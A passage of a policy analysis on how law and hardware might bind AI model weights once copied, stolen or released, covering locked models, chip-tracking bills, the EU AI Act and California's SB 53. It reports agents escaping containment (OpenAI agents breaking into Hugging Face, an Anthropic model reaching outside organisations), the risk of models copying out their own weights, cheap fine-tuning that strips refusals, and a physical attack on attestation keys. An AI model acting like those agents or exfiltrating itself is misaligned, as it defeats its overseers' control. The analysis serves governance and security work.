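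Aguirre designed his caps to prevent superintelligence, not to catch stolen copies. He would start by limiting a running system to 10^20 operations per second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100 chips. Lambert guessed that Claude Mythos runs on 100 chips, a thousandth of that number. At that size, a thief running Mythos would stay far below the cap, and only a licence that named the model and its holder would hinder the thief.

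### Locked models and restricted chips

A developer can lock one model to certain chips without anyone else's cooperation. Those chips can still run other models, and no other chips need to change. Someone who has only the encrypted file can't use the model. But a leaked decrypted copy is an ordinary weight file that runs on any chip with enough memory.

A government could go much further and require every advanced chip to run only approved models, which would also block decrypted copies. The chips would need a list of permitted models rather than forbidden ones, because changing even one weight would give a forbidden model's file a new fingerprint. Any company that fine-tuned a model would then need a new approval. The chips would also have to distinguish AI from other heavy computation, such as weather forecasting, or else run only approved software of any kind.

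| How the copy leaves | Locked model | Restricted chips |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the encrypted file | The thief can't run it. | The thief can't run it. |
| Theft of the key or the decrypted weights | The lock is gone. | The copy runs only on unrestricted chips, provided that approvals name the holder as well as the model. |
| Open release | The developer gives the key away. | The chips can still reject modified versions. |
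| Resale | The lock holds if the key never leaves the protected hardware. | The buyer needs an approval. |
| Redeployment by the same firm | The firm has to approve the new software. | The firm may need a new approval. |

A locked model is most useful in a resale, because the seller no longer has to trust the buyer to run the filter or delete the weights. The key server releases the key only if the filter is in place, and the buyer's staff never have the key, so they can't leak it. The seller can let the permission lapse when the licence ends.

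Redeployment also becomes safer. When the firm turns its code checker into an email assistant, the software changes, so the fingerprints no longer match. The model then won't start until someone has looked at the new set-up and approved it, though they may do so carelessly.

The lock is weaker against theft from the developer. Researchers train, test and modify a model before its release, and much of that work is easier with decrypted weights. A lock on the finished product would not have protected the unfinished models that intruders reached at Fireworks AI. A developer that wanted full protection would have to keep the weights encrypted from the start of training.

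An open release removes the hardware restriction entirely, since anyone can download the weights in usable form. A developer could instead publish the encrypted file and send the key to any approved machine that requests it. Users could then run the model on their own machines, but much as with a hosted service, they couldn't study or retrain it, which is much of the reason for wanting open weights.

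### Chips already sold and small models

Restricting new chips leaves a gap because Nvidia alone has already sold millions of unrestricted ones. A software update could add some controls to chips with the right hardware, but owners can decline the update or keep the machine offline. Some chips are also beyond the reach of the authorities who would make the rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

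The most thorough plan for dealing with existing chips relies at first on inspection rather than locks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, then move large groups of chips into monitored sites. Inspectors would begin with physical access to the chips while member countries developed tamper-resistant controls that could detect whether a chip was training a new AI or running an existing one.

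Outside the monitored sites, the treaty would allow no more than 16 H100s or their equivalent in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total. GLM-5.3 takes up 753 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so an unmonitored site could run it. At the same precision, a model of the size Lambert guessed for Mythos would not fit. Scher and colleagues intend this, because they set the limit to prevent dangerous training and want people to keep using today's AI. But their treaty would still let people run many open models without supervision.

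Smaller models don't need data-centre chips. At half a byte per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good laptop. To restrict models of this size, a government would have to control ordinary personal computers.

The gap is likely to widen. Aguirre cites a study which found that the cost of a given level of computing performance has fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, $500,000 worth of hardware would cost about $84,000 after five years:

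500,000 × 0.7^5 ≈ 84,000

The same study found that the computing needed for a given performance at recognising images fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, or almost 100 over five years. Aguirre concedes that if the most capable AI followed this trend, a limit on computing would not stay useful for long. But the unrestricted chips now in use will wear out. If all new chips had controls, the old chips would matter less and less for running the largest models, though they could still run small ones.

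### Confidential computing in practice

The parts needed for a locked model are already on sale. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for AI chips with the H100 in 2022, and its Blackwell generation also encrypts the traffic between chips, which matters for models too large for one chip. Apple has used attestation in its Private Cloud Compute service since 2024, so an iPhone sends a request only to a server that can prove it is running software Apple has made public for inspection. A locked model relies on much the same technology, but uses it to protect the developer's weights from the user rather than the user's data from Apple.

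AI developers have taken an interest in using this machinery to protect their weights. In 2024 OpenAI called for chips that would keep weights encrypted until they reached the processor. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published work on designing such systems in 2025. In April of that year Google announced that customers could run its Gemini models in their own data centres on Blackwell chips, with confidential computing to protect both the customer's data and the model. This resembles the resale case in the table, since the customer owns the machine but isn't supposed to see the weights.

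The main published weakness is to attacks by people with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers reported placing a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovering the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation. They could then make an unprotected machine, including one with Nvidia AI chips, pass as a protected one. The equipment cost less than $1,000, although using it took considerable skill. Intel and AMD responded that they don't claim their designs withstand physical attacks of this kind.

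That is a reasonable position if the aim is to protect a customer from a dishonest employee at a cloud company with guards and cameras. It is much less reassuring if the aim is to protect weights from the owner of the building. A claim that a locked model is bounded must therefore state what resources it assumes an attacker has, as every model bound must, and here those resources must include time alone with the hardware.

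The number of machines matters as well. If 1,000 machines hold a locked model, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of giving up the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The developer can stop sending keys to a machine it knows has been compromised, but it can't recover anything that has already leaked from that machine. A locked model is therefore safest when it runs at a few well-guarded sites, which are also where ordinary custody works best.

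### The chip-security bills

American legislators have mostly been working on the simpler problem of finding out where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make it harder to smuggle chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

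By June 2026, the requirement had become modest. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered that month for the annual defence bill, would give the Commerce Department a year to mandate a security mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted exported AI chips. Timed messages of the kind Aguirre describes would qualify, but so would regular inspections or sworn statements from a trusted American company. The amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or changes to the hardware. It excludes chips inside the United States and chips not meant for data centres.

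The amendment's provisions don't depend on which model a chip is running. The bill's original text, as reproduced on congress.wiki, included a study of "workload verification" (ways to check what a chip is computing), but the 2026 amendment doesn't mention it. Officials would still have to study how to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, and estimate what it would cost someone to defeat each method on a large scale. That estimate would help anyone designing a way to tie weights to approved hardware.

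By July 2026, Senate negotiators planned to put the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills into the defence package, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report on Senator Banks' website. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the negotiators needed, and expected the text of the package within days.

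Nvidia moved in the same direction on 30 November, when it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. Nvidia said more than 100,000 chips are covered. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the programme as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

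Location checks have limits even as a way to track chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, favours checking location with timed messages, backed by physical inspections. It concludes that this system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. A location check also can't stop a smuggled chip from running a stolen model. It can only show officials that the chip has moved or stopped responding.

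### Surveillance, central power and cost

Critics worry that chips reporting to an authority would be used for surveillance. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that timed messages can verify a chip's location without enabling government surveillance. This is true of the messages themselves, which carry no information about what the chip is doing. But Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, which is more than a timed message reveals. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

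Restricted chips would make the privacy problem more serious, because someone would have to know which models people run in order to approve them. Aguirre expects privacy objections and suggests limiting oversight to measurements of computing use, with no access to data or models, and opening the monitoring software to inspection. That would be enough to enforce a cap on total computing but not a rule about particular models, because two models of the same size use computing in much the same way.

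The objection about central power is harder to answer. Whoever can withhold permission can shut down a hospital's AI as easily as a criminal's, and can threaten to do so. Aguirre admits that at the national level his plan looks a lot like "a nationalization of computation", though he prefers it to a merger of governments with the leading AI companies. He suggests requiring signatures from several governors. If renewing a permission took any three of five signatures, no single government could shut down a rival's machines, but three acting together could. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but argue that the present course carries a greater risk of it. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming have little reason to accept the treaty's risks.

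The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could weaken the security of the systems that the chips run. A remote off switch would be more dangerous, because an attacker who seized the key server could stop every machine that depends on it. The drafters of the 2026 amendment seem to have recognized the security risk, since the amendment does not direct officials to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's security.

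Foreign customers may also prefer Chinese chips to American ones that report to Washington. The Center for AI Safety argues instead that officials will approve more exports if they can verify where the chips are. Both effects are plausible. The amendment would let the Commerce Department waive the rules if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would require ten more officials and $12 million over 2026–2031. This excludes most of what exporters would spend, because the office does not count export licence conditions as a mandate on business. In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology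 Review Reports* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not confirm this, though its decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers suggests that locating chips is practical.

Checking models would take far more work than locating chips, because somebody would have to review and sign every new version of every model. People who strip the guardrails from open models would also not submit their versions for approval.

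## Where present law places its duties

People who remove the guardrails from an open model and post the result usually don't ask permission. Whether they or the original developer have any duties under AI law depends on whether lawmakers attached those duties to the model, a system built around it, the company that trained it, or a particular copy.

| What the duty attaches to | Example | Who has the duty after the weights move |
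|---|---|---|
| The model | EU duties for general-purpose AI models | The original developer, unless a later holder changes the model a great deal |
| The system | EU duties for AI used in hiring, policing and similar areas | Whoever supplies or uses the new system |
| The company | California's SB 53, which covers developers of the largest models | The same company |
| The copy | Licence terms and export controls | Whoever accepted the licence, or whoever sends the copy abroad |

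Ordinary law on hacking, fraud and negligence applies to everyone in the last column, and to a thief as well.

### Models and systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and AI systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider, usually the company that developed the model and offers it under its own name, must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

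The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines that hold it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this protection should prevent theft, among other things.

Duties for systems depend mainly on what the system is for. Two companies could build hiring tools on the same weights, one that ranks applicants and one that checks job adverts for discriminatory wording. Under draft guidance from May 2026, only the ranking tool would be high-risk, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A system would also be high-risk if its supplier presented it as suitable for anything without excluding high-risk uses. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as employment and critical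 infrastructure, and to August 2028 for safety components in products. The Commission can already fine a company over its model, but the main duties for systems do not yet apply.

One new rule, which had a deadline of 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that make sexual images of children, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A supplier breaks the rule by marketing a system for that purpose or without reasonable safety measures, and a user breaks it by using a system to make such images. Mayer Brown's account of the ban mentions no requirement that the safety measures be in the model's weights, so a filter may be enough.

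The Commission's treatment of safeguards bears on both sets of duties. A company may argue that its model lacks the abilities that create systemic risk, despite the computing used to train it. But it can't use safeguards to avoid the systemic-risk category, since the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. Safeguards do count towards the separate duty to reduce risk, and Sun and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice accepts filters and staged access for this purpose. The sealed data centre would therefore not take the company's model out of the systemic-risk category, but the company could use it to show that it was managing the risk.

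### When a model reaches the market

Most duties for models begin when a provider first makes the model available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. The Commission treats downloads, cloud services, chatbots, mobile apps and physical copies as ways of making a model available. Copying the weights onto a customer's own machines also counts, so a private sale can trigger the duties.

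A contract can shift these duties to someone else. Suppose an American developer sells a model to a Canadian firm, which builds it into a product and sells the product in France. The American developer is normally the model's provider in the EU. But if the developer clearly excluded the EU market when it supplied the model, the Canadian firm becomes the provider and has to document a model it didn't train.

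The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through all its provider's later changes. By this standard, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 seem to be one model because they share a base, although GLM-5.3 is much better at exploiting software flaws. The developer can't stop at its first risk assessment, because it has a duty to assess and reduce systemic risk for as long as the model is in use.

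### Use inside the developer's own walls

A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), a legal commentary, Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and calls the Act's coverage of such use an open question. During this time, the weights are already worth stealing and agents can escape.

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as models developed and used solely for scientific research. But the Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained its own model and used it to decide on loans would probably be covered, while a laboratory that used an unreleased model to write training code for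 the next one might not be.

The first test of the exemption concerns two incidents from the same summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests cover security, including whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

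The Commission may open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers testing. If they are right, a developer could run a badly contained agent in a test without breaching the Act, even though the Act would cover the same agent in a product.

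Publishing a model probably ends its research exemption under the EU AI Act. In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, Wernick and Meding (2026) argue that the scientific exemption covers putting a model to use but not releasing it. A university group that uploads weights alongside a paper could therefore become a provider, with much the same paperwork as a large company. This depends partly on whether the upload is a "commercial activity", and lawyers dispute what that term means.

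### What open release excuses

Providers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for businesses that build on the model. If they are outside the EU, they also don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training material, since published weights reveal little about either.

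None of these exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. Its developer may publish the weights but has the same duties as a company that keeps them private. The Commission's reason for the exemptions is that open models help research and are already transparent, but neither fact reduces the danger a model poses.

To qualify for the exemption, the licence must let people obtain, use, modify and pass on the model. It doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires businesses above a certain number of users to get a separate licence. The developer may restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. A developer can therefore forbid weapons work and keep the exemption, but can't see whether users comply.

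### The one-third test

The Commission considers someone who modifies another provider's model to be the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses computing as a practical sign, and normally treats a change as significant if it took more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is:

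10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

For other general-purpose models the figure is about 3.3 × 10^22. A new provider has to document only the modification. But someone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must also notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them.

Undoing a safeguard takes far less computing than the threshold. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the longest attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. For a model of the same size, computing rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the attack would have to be about 600 times longer to reach one-third of the original computing. Spending $1 million would also fall short of the threshold for a model trained with 10^25 operations. At the price implied by Lambert's estimate for Mythos, that sum rents about 240,000 chip-hours, or at most 8.6 × 10^23 operations,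 which is about a quarter of the threshold.

Sun and colleagues make the same criticism, that a little fine-tuning can get around a model's guardrails while a much larger change to the weights may barely affect what the model does. The Commission concedes that few modifications may reach the threshold at present, and describes the threshold as a rule for the future.

A regulator could still argue that someone who removed the refusals from a systemic-risk model had significantly changed its risk, however little computing it took. The guidelines allow this argument because they treat the computing figure as only an indication. The argument is much harder to make under the Commission's FAQ, which says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and names only the computing test. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

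In explaining the threshold, the Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above one-third will change the systemic risk. This seems to imply that the developer is expected to foresee the effects of smaller ones. On that reading, EU law already includes something like a modification budget, set at a third of the original training. The developer has to assess and reduce the risk within that budget, but doesn't have to guarantee a bound. No known method of training limits into weights would hold against an attacker who used that much training.

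### Europe's code on stolen weights

The Act gives little detail on how to protect weights, so most of the detail is in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025). Independent experts led its drafting, and it covers safety and security in a separate chapter. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't have to convince the Commission in some other way.

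Signatories set a "Security Goal", which states what kinds of attacker their defences should stop. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the measures that follow from this goal, which include protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against network intrusion and insiders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that companies have to check the backgrounds of people who could read or change unreleased weights. They also have to isolate models to reduce the risk that a model copies out its own weights.

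These duties apply to the copies in the company's custody, and they end once it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The code also excuses a company from protecting a model less capable than one anybody can already download. That is reasonable with respect to misuse, since stealing such a model would give a thief little beyond what is already freely available.

If someone takes the weights, the company has to tell the AI Office, even if no one has been hurt. The law firm BCLP gives the deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach as five days, and the code counts copying out the weights as such a breach. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order recalls, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall would work on a hosted model but would not retrieve a stolen or downloaded file.

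### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but which did not become law, dealt directly with copies. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm from a covered model and its derivatives, which included unmodified copies, copies joined to other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with more computing than that, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. For a model just over the 10^26 threshold, the fine-tuning limit was about 30% of the computing used in the original training, close to the figure the EU later chose.

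The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model completely. Legislators limited this requirement to copies and derivatives that the developer controlled, after people who work on open models objected that nobody can shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that it applied to large models without considering whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings, which was in effect a request for a law about deployments.

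A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. It mostly covers what companies have to write down and disclose. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* defines a "frontier developer" as someone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The law's heavier duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan has to cover how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer by outsiders or their own staff.

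SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about internal use. Large developers have to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and, by default, send the state a summary every three months. The law's vocabulary is less precise, because it defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "machine-based system", in words very close to the OECD's definition of an AI system. But it defines model weights separately, so its rules on theft don't depend on this confusion between models and systems.

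California requires developers to report stolen weights in far fewer cases than Europe does. Unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage, also counts as an incident. If weights are stolen but nobody has yet been harmed, the developer doesn't have to tell the state. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

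This is an odd threshold, because a warning is most useful before the thief has used the copy, while defenders can still prepare. The threshold also makes the duty depend on the developer learning that its stolen model was involved in an injury, perhaps many months later and in another country.

### New York and the federal government

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It required large developers to report theft of weights within 72 hours if the theft gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rework it along the lines of SB 53 while keeping the 72-hour deadline. It takes effect in January 2027.

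The federal government briefly tried to control the weights themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

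An export control of this kind applies to each transfer of a copy, whoever makes it. A thief who sent a copy abroad would have committed an export offence in addition to the theft, and an employee who emailed one to a foreign subsidiary might also have committed an export offence. The rule did not cover copies that stayed in the country. Export law can still affect particular models without that rule, as it did with the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

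### Licences and later holders

Developers usually attach conditions to a copy of a model through a licence. The licence lets the first recipient use the weights on certain terms, and it can require them to impose the same terms on anyone they pass the model to. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require people who pass on the model to include the agreement. If everyone complies, the conditions bind every later holder.

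The chain breaks when somebody leaves out the terms, and Tse and colleagues found that people who upload modified versions often do. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so the developer can sue the person who broke the chain but needs a right that holds against everybody, such as copyright, to sue the next holder.

Whether copyright protects weights is uncertain. Copyright covers works with a human author, but a training program sets the weights automatically. The Commission's guidelines describe open-source licensing as a use of copyright when explaining which licences qualify for the exemptions, but they don't settle who owns the weights. If copyright doesn't apply, an open licence may be little more than a contract with those who accepted it.

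A thief has accepted no terms, so the licence does not bind them. The developer has to rely instead on laws against computer intrusion and the theft of trade secrets. Trade secret law can apply to a buyer who knew the file was stolen, but it becomes much less useful once the weights are public, because the information is no longer secret. Someone who downloads a leaked model from a forum months later may not have breached a contract or taken a trade secret. All these remedies also require the developer to find the person and sue them somewhere a court will act.

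### Three disputes over the model and the service

Sun and colleagues examine three cases in which it mattered whether a complaint was about a model or about the system around it.

AlienChat's developers built the companion app on another company's language model. They argued that the ability to write sexual content came with the model and that their app merely exposed it. The Shanghai court instead blamed what they had added, including the system prompt, safety settings and conversation design. The developers have appealed.

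The court could separate the two because the developers had changed the deployment without changing the model. If they had fine-tuned the weights instead, the same reasoning would probably still have made them responsible, since they would have caused the behaviour either way. The reasoning would be harder to apply if the unmodified model wrote such material whenever a user asked.

In the Italian case, OpenAI changed the ChatGPT service without saying publicly whether it had removed personal data used in earlier training. The data protection authority later fined it €15 million. OpenAI both developed the model and ran the service, so the authority could deal with one company about both. If a separate Italian firm had run the chatbot on a downloaded model, the authority could have shut down the firm's service, but the firm could not have undone the training, and every other copy of the weights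 would have remained unchanged.

Clearview AI collected more than 50 billion images from the web and turned the faces into lists of numbers, which its facial recognition software compares with new photographs. In the United States, a settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union stopped Clearview from giving most private organisations access to this database. The settlement did not restrict the recognition algorithm, so Clearview could still sell it without the database. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the stored numbers as biometric data about identifiable people, and Clearview can't operate there.

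The American remedy made some sense, because a copy of the algorithm without the database can compare two faces but can't put a name to a stranger. Most of what people objected to depended on the database, which is separate from the weights. A buyer could still build a new database, and the settlement did nothing about the photographs Clearview had used for training. Removing a database would achieve much less with a language model that can explain how to make a pathogen, because that knowledge is in the weights.

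### Which copy caused the harm

Rules about copies work only if investigators can tell the copies apart. Suppose someone uses an AI to break into a hospital's computers, and the style of the attack suggests a particular model. The model might have been running on the developer's service or a licensed customer's machines, or someone might have run a stolen copy. All three copies have identical weights, so the attack code may not reveal which one wrote it.

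If the developer finds the attack in its own logs, it can identify the account. If it doesn't, and the logs are complete, the attack probably came from another copy of the model. A watermark may help to show whose copy leaked, but only if investigators recover the file that the attacker used.

Agents make this harder because one model can run as thousands of agents that pass work to one another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites *How to Count AIs*, a forthcoming law article by Yonathan Arbel and others on how to distinguish agents when assigning liability. It also argues that the AI Act tacitly assumes that people can draw clear boundaries around a system when they deploy it, and that everyone in the supply chain has a clear role. Both assumptions are weaker for an agent that chooses its own tools, and weaker still for a copy whose operator nobody can identify.

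### One stolen copy and one modified copy

Suppose a large American company has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It sells access in Europe and California, keeps the weights private, and has signed the EU's code. On 1 March it discovers that somebody has copied the weights.

The company has to notify the AI Office by 6 March. If it had not signed the code, the Act would still require it to report a serious incident without undue delay. The Commission could then ask whether the company's security had been adequate, and fine the company if it had not. In California the company has nothing to report yet, although the attorney general could ask whether it had followed its published security plan. If an attack using the stolen copy injures someone in September, and the company learns of the link on 1 October, its report to the state is due by 16 October.

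Someone who steals a model has broken criminal law, but the definitions in AI law fit the thief poorly. The AI Act defines a model's provider as someone who developed the model, or had it developed, and put it on the market. A thief who sells access has only put it on the market, and none of the Commission's examples of a provider is a thief. The thief might count as the provider of a new system, with duties that depend on the system's purpose. Under SB 53, the thief is not a frontier developer because they have not trained a model.

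Suppose the company publishes the weights instead. A programmer downloads them, spends a few thousand dollars removing the model's refusals, and posts the result for free. In the EU, the company has all the duties of a systemic-risk provider, because open release doesn't exempt it from any of them. The guidelines seem to imply that it should have considered this kind of modification before release. In California, the company must publish a report on the model by the time of release, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks.

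The EU's one-third threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations in this case, and the programmer used a tiny fraction of that. The programmer is not a provider unless a regulator successfully argues that the change in risk is enough by itself. If the upload was a hobby, it may not count as a commercial activity either. SB 53 treats someone as a frontier developer only if they used more than 10^26 operations themselves, so the programmer has no duties under it.

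If a German company then downloads the modified version to build a tool for ranking job applicants, it will have the duties of the provider of a high-risk system from December 2027. These duties concern the tool and its effect on applicants. They give the company no control over the programmer's upload, which anyone else can still download.

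## Whether a legal bound must follow the model

Current AI law gives almost no duties to a programmer who strips the safeguards from a published model and posts the result, and its definitions fit a thief poorly. Campaigners who want new law therefore have to decide what it should attach to. One answer is that a legal bound must go wherever the weights go. The argument for it has four steps:

1. The law aims to exclude certain outcomes, such as an AI helping somebody to start a pandemic, wherever the model runs.
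2. A deployment bound limits the AI in one deployment.
3. Copies of the weights can leave that deployment, and nobody can recall them.
4. So the law must either bound the model itself or attach equivalent bounds to every copy.

The second step is true by definition. People can reasonably dispute the aim, the claim about copies and the conclusion.

### Excluding an outcome or making it less likely

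Most safety law doesn't require harm to be ruled out entirely. Regulators approve aircraft that occasionally crash and medicines that occasionally kill, because they judge the remaining risk low enough. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a summary of its campaign, would require companies to "demonstrate that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities before they run ...", which sounds like a demand for certainty. Under ControlAI's 2026 draft bill, however, a minister would prescribe precautions for developers and explain to Parliament why these give "a reasonable degree of assurance" against the risks and restrict no more than the risks require. Some risk could remain under that standard.

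If the law only has to keep risk below a limit, the argument needs numbers. For a model that one company hosts:

total yearly risk ≈ r₀ + p × r₁

Here r₀ is the risk from the company's own deployment, p is the chance that a copy escapes during the year, and r₁ is the yearly risk that an escaped copy would add. Under the earlier limit of one in ten million a year, r₁ can be at most two in a million if the chance of theft is 5%, even if r₀ is zero. If the company published the weights, p would be 1, and r₁ could be at most one in ten million.

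So custody of that quality loosens the requirement on the model by a factor of 20, and custody with a 1% yearly chance of theft loosens it by a factor of 100. The practical difference is probably larger, because a published model has far more holders than a stolen one, which raises r₁.

A law of this kind can allow a model with no lasting bound in its weights if p and r₁ are low enough. But a regulator can't approve the model by looking at the deployment alone, because p × r₁ stays in the sum however well the company runs its data centre.

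### How much risk a copy adds

r₁ counts only the risk that the copy adds, which is called marginal risk. It may be small, because one more copy changes little if a criminal can already get the same help from another model. Developers of open models rely heavily on marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues gave it more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company could not usefully intervene once the model was out.

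They compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open models and with a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without refusing. The unrestricted o3 represented the most an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful question into innocent parts. The comparison therefore treats everything a closed model knows as already available to attackers. If the safeguards on closed services stop most people, it makes an open release look less significant than it is.

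Evidence on marginal risk is generally thin. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, and Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

Comparing each release with the last can also hide a steady rise. Suppose that each of ten releases adds 7% to the risk from the models already available. Each looks minor by itself, but together they nearly double the risk:

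1.07^10 ≈ 1.97

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated trend should change the threshold for release. A regulator could go further and compare every release with what people could download in a fixed year, so that the baseline doesn't rise with each release.

The marginal risk argument is least reassuring for a leading closed model. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that open models consistently trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. Someone who stole one of the best closed models would therefore have abilities that nobody could download for most of a year. After that, the stolen copy would add less and less risk, but only because anyone could get the same abilities.

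### Whether copies get out, and who can run them

The claim about copies is partly a guess. Nobody can recall a copy from a stranger's computer, but whether a copy will get out depends on how well people guard the model, and their security is stronger against criminals than against major powers.

A copy also does little harm if the holder can't run it. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models take so much computing and expertise to serve and retrain that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. This is a fair point about a model that needs 100 chips, but it weakens as costs fall, and one capable team can post a smaller or stripped version for everyone else. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous ability to larger models, which means safeguards matter most on the models that are hardest to run.

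Because of the expense, a person who needs 100 chips will usually rent them, and the law could require the owner to ask who the customer is. That check would not cover someone running a small model on a laptop, who doesn't need to rent chips from a cloud company.

### Putting the duties on companies

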